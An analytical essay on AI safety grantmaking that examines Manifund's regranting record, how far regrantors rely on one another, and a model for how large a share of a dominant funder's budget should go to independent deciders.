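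Other funders followed. Timaeus received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that year, and grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient in 2025. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, which had won Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) uses that grant to value the original $143,000 as if it were an investment in a startup:

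1. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023, including Manifund's share.
2. Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million.
3. $32 million is 53 times as much as $600,000.
4. The $143,000 is therefore now worth 53 times as much, or $7.6 million.

This is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had regranted in total, so Manifund concludes that the one grant would pay for the whole programme.

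The calculation assumes that Timaeus sells the same share of its "impact equity" every year, but it ignores that each new sale dilutes earlier investors' stakes, as is normal in startup investing. If the share were 20%, sales in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would leave the first backers with 0.8³, or 51%, of their original stake. Their $143,000 would then be worth $3.9 million, which doesn't cover the programme. It would also fall short with any annual share above about 12%. The 20% credit in the second step is also a guess, though Manifund considers it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.

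The main problem is that a single buyer sets the price, and correcting the finance wouldn't change that. If Coefficient had given Resolution $320 million, the 2023 grant would be worth twice as much, even if the research were the same. The $7.6 million measures how strongly Manifund's regrantors agreed with the dominant funder and how much earlier they reached the same opinion.

Suppose one regrantor funds ten projects that Coefficient will also support three years later. Another funds ten that Coefficient never supports because it underrates their framing, and five of them turn out to be very valuable. Manifund's method would credit the first regrantor with very high returns and the second with a total loss. Manifund advises donors to consider which regrantors have made the best returns when deciding where to give. If donors measured returns this way, their money would move to the first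 regrantor, and regranting would fund the projects Coefficient would choose, only earlier.

Early funding is still useful. Hoogland said the money let Timaeus start months sooner than it otherwise could have, which may matter if AI progress is fast. He also thought public support from Manifund's regrantors probably played a significant role in securing later grants. If he is right, the later funders' approval was partly a result of the first grant, as in an information cascade, so it isn't fully independent confirmation that the grant was good.

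The valuation also leaves out what the research found. Timaeus's first project was meant to test whether a research agenda was viable, so a convincing "no" would have been useful, but this method would have valued it at nothing. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, concluded that the agenda had proved viable and pointed to numerous papers, but admitted that he wasn't well placed to assess it himself.

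A second Timaeus project on Manifund had more ordinary results. The group asked for $670,000 to pursue four lines of work and received $80,680. According to Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), it never built the planned detector for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) and didn't attempt a study of one way to get round a model's safeguards. The other two lines fed into published papers. This isn't a bad record given how little of the requested money the group received. An outside expert would learn more about the agenda's prospects from this update than from the size of the Resolution grant.

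The case also doesn't establish that the regrantors saw value where Open Philanthropy had seen none. Ryan Kidd, one of the four, wrote that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund seemed more reluctant to fund Timaeus, "or at least slower". The proposal mentions applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to another programme called Lightspeed, but none to Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy hadn't yet evaluated the project, the regrantors were faster but didn't necessarily judge it better.

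Manifund counts several other grants among its successes, and some of the evidence for them is better. It paid $190,000 towards a set of questions that researchers now use as a standard test of whether a model has forgotten hazardous knowledge. It gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which became a set of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Adoption by researchers is limited evidence, but it depends less on one funder's opinion. Manifund picked these examples in hindsight from more than 300 grants, so they show the quality of its best grants rather than its typical ones.

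### Grants that Manifund thought fitted poorly

Richardson also discussed three grants that he considered a poor use of regranting, though not necessarily of money:

| Grantee | Amount | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for a new AI benchmark | $200,000 | Confidential plans; might speed up AI capabilities |
| Center for AI Safety, for a publishing platform | $250,000 | The regrantor ran the organisation |
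| SaferAI, for general support | $100,000 | An inexperienced leadership growing quickly |

Manifund deserves some credit for publishing this while it was raising money. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputed the inclusion of his grant, pointing out that the platform was only a couple of weeks old. Adam Gleave defended his support for SaferAI, arguing that it was one of very few policy groups with any traction in the EU, and noted that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

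Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, noticed that all three grants were large, went to organisations that already had money, and came from a single, very busy regrantor. Most of these are sensible warning signs for people who are supposed to find overlooked projects. But treating a single backer as a warning sign discourages independent judgment. If only one of 13 experts likes a project, that expert may be mistaken, or the other 12 may undervalue it, and regranting is one of the few ways to fund such a project.

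Richardson would have been happier with the Epoch grant if several regrantors had contributed, since that would be "further evidence" that the project deserved money. He also wondered whether the benchmark's lack of other funding meant that Epoch's existing backers valued it less. Both are reasonable concerns for a cautious donor, but a regrantor who reasons this way will rarely fund something that the rest of the field has rejected.

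### How far regrantors rely on each other

Richardson cited Timaeus as a project that several experts had supported, but the four didn't reach their opinions independently. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and gave most of the money. According to Manifund, Kidd and Rachel Weinberg then added money because Hubinger had funded and endorsed the project. Weinberg was building Manifund's website at the time, and Chen said he and Weinberg had $50,000 budgets mainly so that they could test the site as users.

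Kidd contributed some independent evidence about the team but very little about the agenda. He co-directs MATS, so he had seen Hoogland's work there, and he had watched another of the group's leaders give a talk. But in his published reasons he wrote that he didn't "entirely grasp the research direction", even after reading several posts about it, and he cited Hubinger's grant as evidence. His approach was sensible for a $20,000 grant.

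Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists the date, regrantor and approximate amount of each grant, which makes it possible to see how often regrantors back the same projects. Between April 2025 and June 2026 they made 146 grants to 88 projects:

| Regrantors supporting the project | Projects | Money |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63 | about $0.70 million |
| Two or more | 25 | about $1.28 million |

About 65% of the money went to projects that more than one regrantor supported. Chen often adds a small amount to a project that someone else is funding. Excluding his grants, only 16 projects had two or more backers, but they still received slightly over half of the money.

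The largest sum, $365,000, came from five regrantors in February 2026 and went to Forethought, which researches how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. The following month, four regrantors gave about $10,000 each to Transluce, which works on overseeing AI systems. Ethan Perez, Alexandra Bates and Lauren Mangla gave about $310,000 between them over the whole period, all to projects that at least one other regrantor besides Chen also supported.

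Becker, at the other extreme, gave about three quarters of the $350,000 he granted to projects that no other regrantor funded. But he too relied on other people's judgment of these projects. His largest grant was $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, and he called his opinion of it "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Those colleagues may still have been more independent of the other regrantors than the regrantors were of each other.

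Some of this overlap may reflect merit, and an expensive project may need several regrantors because many have budgets of only about $100,000. Overlap becomes a problem when a donor treats the number of backers as a measure of quality. The five regrantors who supported Forethought would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones if their errors had a correlation of 0.6.

Some grants do seem to depart from the prevailing view. In 2024 Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which helps academics from other sciences work on AI safety. He thought his own programme had a better overall strategy, but he had noticed the larger funders moving away from basic research, some of which might become critical if the usual approaches fail. He didn't know how to evaluate such research, so he was content to let PIBBSS choose it. Regrantors can therefore fund agendas outside their own framing by letting someone with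 a different framing decide.

Thomas Larsen has also backed unusual work. He gave $40,000 to a project on building standalone world-models, which no other regrantor funded. He gave another $40,000 to a project on acausal interactions, in which AI systems influence each other's choices by predicting them, without communicating. Before funding that project, he asked several people he trusted in the area and received only positive references. Those references are less reassuring if everyone working on such an obscure subject is enthusiastic about it.

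### Where regrantors come from

Manifund's list of people it would like to fund in 2026 suggests that the pool will remain fairly close-knit. Manifund (2026) names 34 candidates, not all of whom had agreed to take part. Six work at Anthropic, including Hubinger, Perez and now Becker. Only one is listed under people with interesting networks, and Manifund acknowledges that it could use more who would bring in different fields, countries and age groups.

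Four candidates, including Hoogland, are founders or researchers whom Manifund funded early in their careers. Manifund considers this a strength because it gives people who have succeeded more influence over the next round of grants. This works well if success reflects merit. But Hubinger mentored Hoogland and then funded him, and Hoogland may now choose grants himself. If Hoogland shares an error in Hubinger's view of alignment, that error will affect how both of their budgets are spent.

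*Find funding fast* announces another public funding channel for small AI safety projects, and the channel's first three reviewers are all Manifund regrantors. Someone who applies to both can therefore be rejected twice on the basis of the same people's opinions. Manifund has made some effort to limit such overlap by favouring candidates without other good ways of making grants, and only two of its 34 regrantors, Oliver Habryka and Richard Ngo, are among the evaluators listed for Lightcone Commons.

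### Comparing regrants with the main funder's decisions

Checking regrants against the main funder's records, as suggested earlier, can separate local knowledge from independent judgment. It can also reveal grants where the regrantor was merely quicker or had fewer restrictions:

| Main funder's position when the regrantor decided | What a successful grant suggests |
|---|---|
| Had never heard of the project | Local knowledge |
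| Had declined it on its merits | Independent judgment |
| Liked it but couldn't fund it for legal or reputational reasons | Flexibility |
| Was still considering it and later funded it | Speed |

Few regrants may count as evidence of independent judgment, because Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself and has never formally declined many of the projects on Manifund. One of Coefficient's grantmakers could score a random sample of these projects before seeing the regrantors' views.

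The results would need careful interpretation, because even an excellent regrantor will have a low success rate with projects that someone else has rejected. In the earlier example, a fifth of applications are good, and each evaluator approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the others. Only about 10% of the projects the main funder rejects are good. If a regrantor with independent errors chooses from these, 20% of her grants will be good, compared with 37% of the main funder's. That is still about twice the rate she would achieve by choosing among the rejected projects at random.

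The fair comparison is with projects that both the main funder and the regrantor rejected, about 4% of which would be good in this example. With 50 projects in each group, the difference between 20% and 4% would probably be large enough to notice. A regrantor who always made the same mistakes as the main funder would approve none of the projects the main funder rejected.

### Scoring both portfolios blind

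Comparing outcomes takes years. A funder could find out sooner whether regrantors and the main funder's grantmakers have different tastes by asking both groups to score a mix of regrants and the main funder's grants, with the source hidden. The scorers shouldn't include anyone who chose the grants, since they would tend to repeat their original errors.

Suppose three regrantors and three members of the main funder's staff all score the same 50 regrants and 50 staff grants of similar size. For each grant, the funder subtracts the staff's average score from the regrantors' average. The grant's true merit is part of both averages, so it cancels out, leaving only differences in bias and noise. The funder then checks whether the result is higher, on average, for the regrants than for the staff grants.

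If a single score has an error variance of 300, as in the earlier reliability example, the difference for one grant has a variance of 300/3 + 300/3 = 200. The comparison between the two portfolios then has a standard error of √(200/50 + 200/50), or about 2.8 points, so a gap of six points on a 100-point scale would be fairly clear evidence that the groups prefer different grants. This assumes that errors on different grants are unrelated, so it would be better to have many people score a few grants each than to have the same six people score them all.

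A gap close to zero would suggest that the regrantors had mainly supplied information, as the Future Fund's figures also seem to show, though both groups could still share a bias. A large gap would show that their tastes differ, but not whose is better. The source of well-known grants would also be hard to hide in such a small field, although the scorers could read the original proposals with the names removed.

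### Letting outsiders judge the results

To learn whose judgment is better, the funder needs people outside both groups to assess the finished work, preferably people who frame the problems differently. They should judge each project by how well it answered its original question and ignore how much money it raised afterwards. Manifund is well suited to this because applicants state their goals in advance in public proposals. For Timaeus, an outside mathematician or machine learning researcher could assess how much the first six months revealed about whether developmental interpretability is viable.

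Such reviewers could also compare Manifund's 63 projects with a single backer against the 25 with several. If the two groups did equally well for their cost, agreement among regrantors would be a poor guide to quality, and Manifund would have less reason to prefer grants that several of them support. The comparison would be rough, since the shared projects tend to be larger and some of the single-backer projects are travel grants.

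Manifund could measure how much regrantors' endorsements influence one another with a small experiment. For a random half of new proposals, it could hide other regrantors' comments and grants until each regrantor who looks at the proposal has privately recorded whether she would fund it. If about as many of these projects attracted several backers as before, that would mean regrantors mostly reach their judgments independently. A large drop would mean that many endorsements had been copied from other regrantors. Hiding comments for a few days would slow some decisions and temporarily deprive regrantors of useful information, but they could still read each other's reasons before any money moved.

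## How large the hedge should be

Blind scoring and outside review could show a funder whether independent deciders judge projects differently from its own staff. The funder would still have to choose how much money to give those deciders. That money is a hedge against errors in the funder's main judgment. The best amount depends on how good the deciders are and how much the funder doubts its own judgment.

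### A model of the hedge

The following model is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the funder's whole network, meaning its staff and everyone they consult, has a probability q of being wrong about which agendas matter. The funder gives a share s of its budget to independent deciders and spends the rest on a main portfolio of agendas its network favours. If the network is right, only the main portfolio achieves anything. If the network is wrong, the main portfolio achieves nothing, and the deciders have a probability h of finding a useful agenda.

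If u(x) is the good that a share x of the budget does when it goes to useful work, the expected good is:

**(1 − q) × u(1 − s) + q × h × u(s)**

The best s is the point where moving one more dollar into the hedge gains exactly as much as it loses. With logarithmic returns, the good done by an extra dollar is proportional to 1/x, so at the best point (1 − q)/(1 − s) = qh/s. Solving for s gives:

**s = qh / (1 − q + qh)**

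With square-root returns, an extra dollar does good in proportion to 1/√x, and the same steps give:

**s / (1 − s) = [qh / (1 − q)]²**

With constant returns, the funder should put everything where it is most likely to pay off, so it should fund the hedge only if qh is greater than 1 − q.

| Chance the network is wrong (q) | Chance the deciders then succeed (h) | Best hedge, logarithmic returns | Best hedge, square-root returns |
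|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 18% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.2% |

Suppose a grantmaker sees a 30% chance that her network is wrong, and returns are logarithmic. The best hedge is then 30% of the money if the deciders are certain to find a useful agenda, 18% if they succeed half the time, and 4% if they succeed one time in ten.

The deciders can fail by sharing the network's mistake or by choosing badly for reasons of their own. Future Fund staff thought they would have made about 80% of their regrantors' grants by value anyway. If this meant that regrantors had an 80% chance of sharing the staff's mistake, and those who didn't share it found something useful half the time, h would be 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Staff produced the 80% figure for another purpose, so this use of it is loose, but it shows how quickly a hedge loses its value when the deciders resemble the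 funder.

The funder can also try to raise h by finding better deciders. With square-root returns and q at 0.3, raising h from 0.1 to 0.5 does as much good as a 4.4% larger budget. For a funder that spends $1 billion a year, as Coefficient Giving expects to, that is worth $44 million. Searching for capable people outside the usual circles would cost far less.

### The cost of choosing the wrong share

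Few funders know how fast their returns diminish, and the best hedge size differs greatly between the two curves. The next table shows what share of its budget a funder in effect wastes with hedges of different sizes, when q is 0.3 and h is 0.5.

| Hedge | Loss with logarithmic returns | Loss with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 30% | 4% | 13% |

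A hedge of about 10% is close to optimal under either curve, so a funder that accepts these values of q and h doesn't need to decide which curve is right.

Under the logarithmic curve, an agenda's first few dollars do an enormous amount of good, so some hedge is always best, however poor the deciders are. A more realistic curve would limit the value of those first dollars. Suppose an agenda's first dollar does only twice as much good as a dollar given once the agenda has a tenth of the budget, and returns otherwise diminish in the same way. The best hedge then falls from 18% to 11%, and the funder shouldn't hedge at all if h is below about 0.2.

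The model also treats the deciders' grants as worthless when the network is right, which makes the hedge look too small. People with local knowledge would find some good projects even then. If they had a 10% chance in that case of finding another agenda as useful as the main portfolio, the best hedge would rise from 18% to 24% with logarithmic returns, and from 4% to 9% with square-root returns.

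Funders can also easily overestimate q, the chance that everything in the main portfolio is useless. A funder that supports control, interpretability and theory may well have ranked them in the wrong order even though at least one of them is useful. Noise in the ranking is a reason to divide money more evenly among the agendas the network already likes, as in the three-agenda example. The hedge is for the case where the good agenda is missing from the network's list or has a score close to zero.

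### The case for betting big

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for bold giving. He called philanthropy a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and said he would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if it could do enough good. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

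He concluded that as few people as possible should set strategy and make decisions. He argued that a compromise among many people tends to be defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinarily good, because the best ideas often depend on knowledge that is hard to pass on. He wanted the person who knew most about a cause to largely determine its grants.

Karnofsky also knew that this would expose the organisation to shared bias. Many of his advisers were friends from the effective altruism movement, and he lived with some like-minded people. He thought excluding them would sacrifice too much impact, because a handful of projects would account for most of it and these people were the most likely to recognise those projects. Instead, he wanted staff to disclose their relationships, look for the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues without such ties. If a grant still had strong support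 from friends and little from anyone else, he was willing to make it.

This in effect assumes that h is low for outsiders. If recognising a great project takes years of shared context, people without that context will mostly fund worse projects, even when the insiders are wrong.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving added arguments from urgency. It expects transformative AI soon, and it says that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. It expects to turn down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Its largest grantee, Resolution, also wants to be large. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its founders write that they already expect to need more researchers, computing power and money than the grant provides.

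If alignment methods help only once they are nearly complete, returns increase up to that point, and neither curve in the model applies. Suppose each method needs 60% of the budget before it is useful, so the funder can complete only one. With q at 0.3 and h at 0.5, the network's choice has a 70% chance of being useful, against 15% for the deciders', so the funder should give everything to the network's choice. But if the deciders' agenda needs only a tenth of the budget, the funder can afford both. A hedge in such a field should go to a few agendas that the funder can finish paying for, because 4% of the budget split among 20 people might complete nothing.

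### What hits-based giving leaves open

A willingness to accept failure doesn't by itself favour putting the money into one agenda. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants, each with a 10% chance of a hit. If the grants succeed or fail independently, there is an 88% chance of at least one hit. If they all succeed or fail together because they depend on the same framing, the chance of any hit is only 10%. The average number of hits is two in both cases, so a funder that values every hit equally has no reason to prefer one set over the other. But if one good solution might largely solve the problem, the second set is far worse.

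Karnofsky's argument is also mainly about who decides on each grant, and it fits a system of independent decision-makers fairly well. He wrote that he would be more optimistic about a world in which individuals pursue ideas they are excited about than one in which they first reach consensus. A single funder whose staff consult the same advisers could follow his rule on every grant without creating that world.

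His examples support the same conclusion. McCormick backed research that other funders were neglecting, so she was the kind of independent decision-maker a hedge would pay for. But these are famous successes, and Karnofsky acknowledged that survivorship bias might affect such a list. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of how often the approach works and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out. Such a study would also help set the size of a hedge if it recorded which hits the dominant funders of the time had turned down.

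Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* is a little more cautious than the 2016 essay it updates. Coefficient suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favour less risky grants in some cases. It still doesn't require consensus, and it once took a grant from proposal to approval in three days. It lists gene drives against malaria among the bets that haven't succeeded, since they have advanced scientifically but not yet saved lives.

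### The case for spreading

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that alignment teams should work from different assumptions so that "at least some of us will be right". For example, teams can make different assumptions about how closely future AI systems will resemble present ones. Researchers can learn a lot from testing current systems if the resemblance is close, but theory looks more useful if it isn't. She judged an agenda partly by whether it covered a reasonable assumption nobody else was exploring, so she valued MIRI's controversial work.

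Krakovna's list of neglected assumptions shows how hard it is to hedge well. It included modular systems and less popular algorithms for training agents, but not advanced AI growing out of models trained to predict text. Her discussion did mention learning from human feedback, which later became a standard way to train those models. She thought carefully about the possibilities and still missed much of what mattered, which suggests that h is well below 1 even for someone trying to be different. An assumption can also be neglected because it is unlikely, so coverage alone is a poor guide to how much money an agenda should get.

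Another argument for spreading funding is that safety measures protect better together when their failures are less correlated. If a company uses two protections that each fail 20% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail together only 4% of the time. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail 12% of the time, and if they always coincide, the second protection adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail independently or share the same failures. An agenda with unusual assumptions may be valuable even if the funder's favourites work fairly well, because it is less likely to fail in the same situations.

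Safety may also require several things to go right. For example, an alignment method achieves little unless it works and companies can afford to use it. If a funder pays only for the most important requirement, a neglected one may undo the benefit. This is a good reason to fund several kinds of work, but it doesn't show that outsiders should choose them, since people in a well-informed network can see that more than one thing is necessary.

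Some people who favour spreading would fund many small, weakly correlated experiments and then expand whatever works. They doubt that anyone can rank agendas reliably while the technology changes so fast, and they worry that funders overlook projects whose value is hard to explain in advance. This approach becomes more affordable as funders have more money, because each experiment displaces less of their favourite work. OpenAI makes a milder version of the argument in support of funding outside research, telling Business Today that independent teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap".

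People who disagree about concentration mostly disagree about the values of the quantities in the model. Karnofsky thought that well-connected specialists were most likely to recognise a hit, which implies a low h for everyone else. Those who want many experiments think that specialists are often wrong together and that no one can predict hits well, so they assume a higher q and have less reason to expect outsiders to do worse. Coefficient's plans for large organisations make sense if returns stay high at that scale, and its sense of urgency makes sense if slow agendas have little time to produce results. Two people who doubt themselves equally can therefore recommend hedges of 0.2% and 18%.

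### Learning from the hedge

A successful hedge would also show the funder that its network had been wrong. Suppose the funder will spend the same budget again in three years. If it recognises that the deciders have found a useful agenda, it moves the whole second budget to that agenda. With square-root returns, q at 0.3 and h at 0.5, the best hedge increases the good done by the first budget by about 2%. If the funder has a 50% chance of recognising a success, the evidence increases the expected good done by the second budget by 11%.

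In this example, the evidence is worth almost five times as much as the hedge's direct results. That justifies asking for results that someone with the opposite framing would accept, but not a much larger hedge, because the funder needs to put only enough money into each experiment to get a clear answer.

Such results sometimes arrive quickly. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that people can interpret, became popular in late 2023. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a report in which a Google DeepMind team described negative results on practical tasks and said it was making the method a lower priority. The report is more convincing because the researchers had worked on the method themselves. But they could test it because it was supposed to help with tasks that already exist. A theory about much more capable systems might get no such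 test before people need to rely on it.

Delay can also reduce the hedge's direct value. If an unfamiliar agenda needs five years and there is an even chance that it will come too late, h falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The best hedge then falls from 18% to 10% with logarithmic returns, and from 4% to 1% with square-root returns. The hedge should shrink in this way only if it is slower than the main portfolio, because a delay that affects both equally leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Coefficient says its thematic AI teams already hedge across different timelines, and last year it started a separate team to plan for transformative AI within a few years.

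If AI companies collapsed in value, AI progress might also slow, which would give slow research agendas more time, but many donors would have less money. One person whose comments Chen collected suggested that funding might be worth much less in that situation. That seems right for urgent work but less so for slow research, so a funder that wants to hedge with slow research has some reason to fund several years of it in advance.

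### Finding enough deciders

A 10% hedge on $1 billion a year is $100 million. Manifund hoped to support 35 regrantors in 2026 with $5 million. To distribute $100 million, each of the 35 would have to give away about $2.9 million, 20 times as much as planned. They would run out of good leads, or spend so long on the work that they became professional grantmakers and lost some of the outside knowledge that made them useful.

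Adding deciders also has limits. A funder will presumably start with the most capable and independent people it can find, so h falls as the hedge grows. If h were 0.5 for the first $20 million and 0.1 for the rest, the funder should probably not go far beyond $20 million. Experienced evaluators are also already short of time. For example, thezvi tells readers planning to give a substantial sum to do their own research, because he made his recommendations in a rush and their priorities may differ from his.

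Researchers may be even scarcer than evaluators. Coefficient says AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. If the hedge draws researchers away from the main agendas, its budget understates how much it takes from them. It takes less if it attracts people who would never have worked on those agendas, such as economists or pure mathematicians. Krakovna praised the Future of Life Institute's early grants for bringing researchers with different backgrounds into the field.

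She also suggested a lottery among proposals that pass a quality test. This needs few evaluators, but it works as a hedge only if someone other than the funder's usual advisers sets the test.

### Counting what other funders do

In the model, s is the hedge's share of all the money going to alignment, whoever provides it. Suppose the main funder spends $1 billion and other funders spend $100 million on agendas that its network overlooks. With q at 0.3, h at 0.5 and logarithmic returns, the best total hedge is about 18% of the $1.1 billion, or $194 million, so the main funder should add $94 million. If half of the other funders' money instead goes to agendas the network favours, the main funder should add $144 million. With square-root returns, the best total hedge is $48 million, so the main funder needn't add anything in either case.

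The size of the hedge can't be found simply by adding up other donors' budgets, because some of that money goes to organisations Coefficient also funds. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of one research organisation. All three may be right to fund it, but none of the money it receives hedges against Coefficient's judgment of that organisation.

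Coefficient Giving's arrangements can also draw other donors towards its choices. It reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. This gives donors who like matching funds a reason to support groups that Coefficient already supports. Coefficient also estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. Some of these grants are for projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund. Funding them fills gaps left by Good Ventures' restrictions, but it doesn't protect the field against Coefficient's errors, because Coefficient picked them.

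The Alignment Project's grants and Coefficient's largest bet partly reflect the same people's view of what alignment needs, even though the project looks more independent because a government institute is in charge and OpenAI contributed money. Resolution says that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team ran the project, and Resolution's founders include several of that team's members and Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist.

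Reed (2026), introducing an interview with Irving, describes Resolution's work as a portfolio of neglected research bets. That variety lowers q but adds little protection against mistakes that Irving's team and Coefficient share.

For each agenda it hardly supports, a funder could use Manifund's *Trace*, a public-source database of AI safety grants, to add up what everyone else gives, and then subtract grants that its own advisers recommended. The database doesn't show who influenced a private donor, so the funder would have to ask.

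### Estimating one's own bias

A funder has to estimate q with the same judgment that q is supposed to measure. If its network is wrong about alignment because everyone accepts the same mistaken framing, they will all report a low q, and asking more members of the network won't help.

Expected good is linear in q, so a funder that thinks its q is equally likely to be 10% or 50% should act as if it were 30%, provided h is the same in both cases. Doubt about q doesn't always call for a bigger hedge. With square-root returns and h at 0.5, a funder that thinks q is 10% when it is really 50% in effect wastes 16% of its budget, and so does one that makes the opposite mistake. With logarithmic returns, underestimating q in effect wastes 32% of the budget, while overestimating it wastes 21%.

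The main difficulty is that the estimate of q is probably too low. A funder can try to correct it by checking how often its circle has been wrong before. Suppose it finds five occasions on which the circle took a clear position on a major question that later evidence settled, and the circle was wrong once. That suggests a q of about 20%, but with only five cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. With h at 0.5 and logarithmic returns, the best hedge would be anywhere from almost nothing to 56%. The funder would also be choosing the cases, and it may not remember questions that its circle never thought to ask.

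Coefficient's admissions are useful but don't fill this gap. Its slowness on technical safety work is a single case. If its models are too optimistic, as it suspects, they may be equally so for all agendas, which would leave the ranking of agendas unchanged.

Disagreement between separate groups is better evidence. If two equally well-informed groups favour framings that can't both be right, each should think it at least 50% likely that its own is wrong. A funder can avoid this conclusion by arguing that its group is better informed, and sometimes that will be true. But the funder should get someone from neither group to check the argument, because members of each group will find it easy to believe that their own is better informed.

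A funder has to separate such disagreement from noise before drawing conclusions from it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456*, Scott Alexander describes a survey meant to do this. He asks people who know AI and grantmaking to weigh the value of about 80 possible achievements in AI safety. A second version asks them to predict how he would answer. If people's own weights had a variance of 10 and their predictions of his had a variance of 7, roughly 7 of the 10 would be noise and 3 would come from different worldviews. This calculation probably overstates the noise, since people also differ about what he believes. And if everyone who answers has the same bias, it won't show up in either version.

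### Facts that should change the hedge

A funder could start with a hedge of around 10% if it finds q = 0.3 and h = 0.5 plausible, and then adjust it. Several observable facts bear on the size:

| What the funder observes | Effect on the hedge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts who score proposals blind rank agendas very differently from staff | Larger | q is probably higher |
| Projects that staff rejected and outsiders funded do well in independent reviews | Larger | q and h are both probably higher |
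| New deciders come from the same employers and training programmes as staff | Smaller, until the funder finds others | h is lower |
| Main grantees can't hire, or leave money unspent | Larger | Returns on the main portfolio are diminishing quickly |
| Main grantees keep producing good work as they grow | Smaller | Returns are holding up |
| Other donors begin to fund the agendas that staff overlook | Smaller contribution from this funder | Others supply part of the hedge |
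| Powerful AI looks likely to arrive sooner | Smaller for slow agendas | They may finish too late |

Resolution will be an early test of how fast returns diminish, because part of its grant depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. If Resolution has to lower its standards to spend the money, Coefficient should give some of its next large grant to others. Resolution's forecast that it will need more is weak evidence, since almost any new organisation would predict the same.

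The funder should write down in advance which results would change the hedge and by how much. Otherwise, staff who believe in the main portfolio will see the results first and then decide whether they count against it. For example, the funder could promise to raise the hedge from 10% to 15% if outside reviewers rate at least a quarter of its rejected projects above its median grant.
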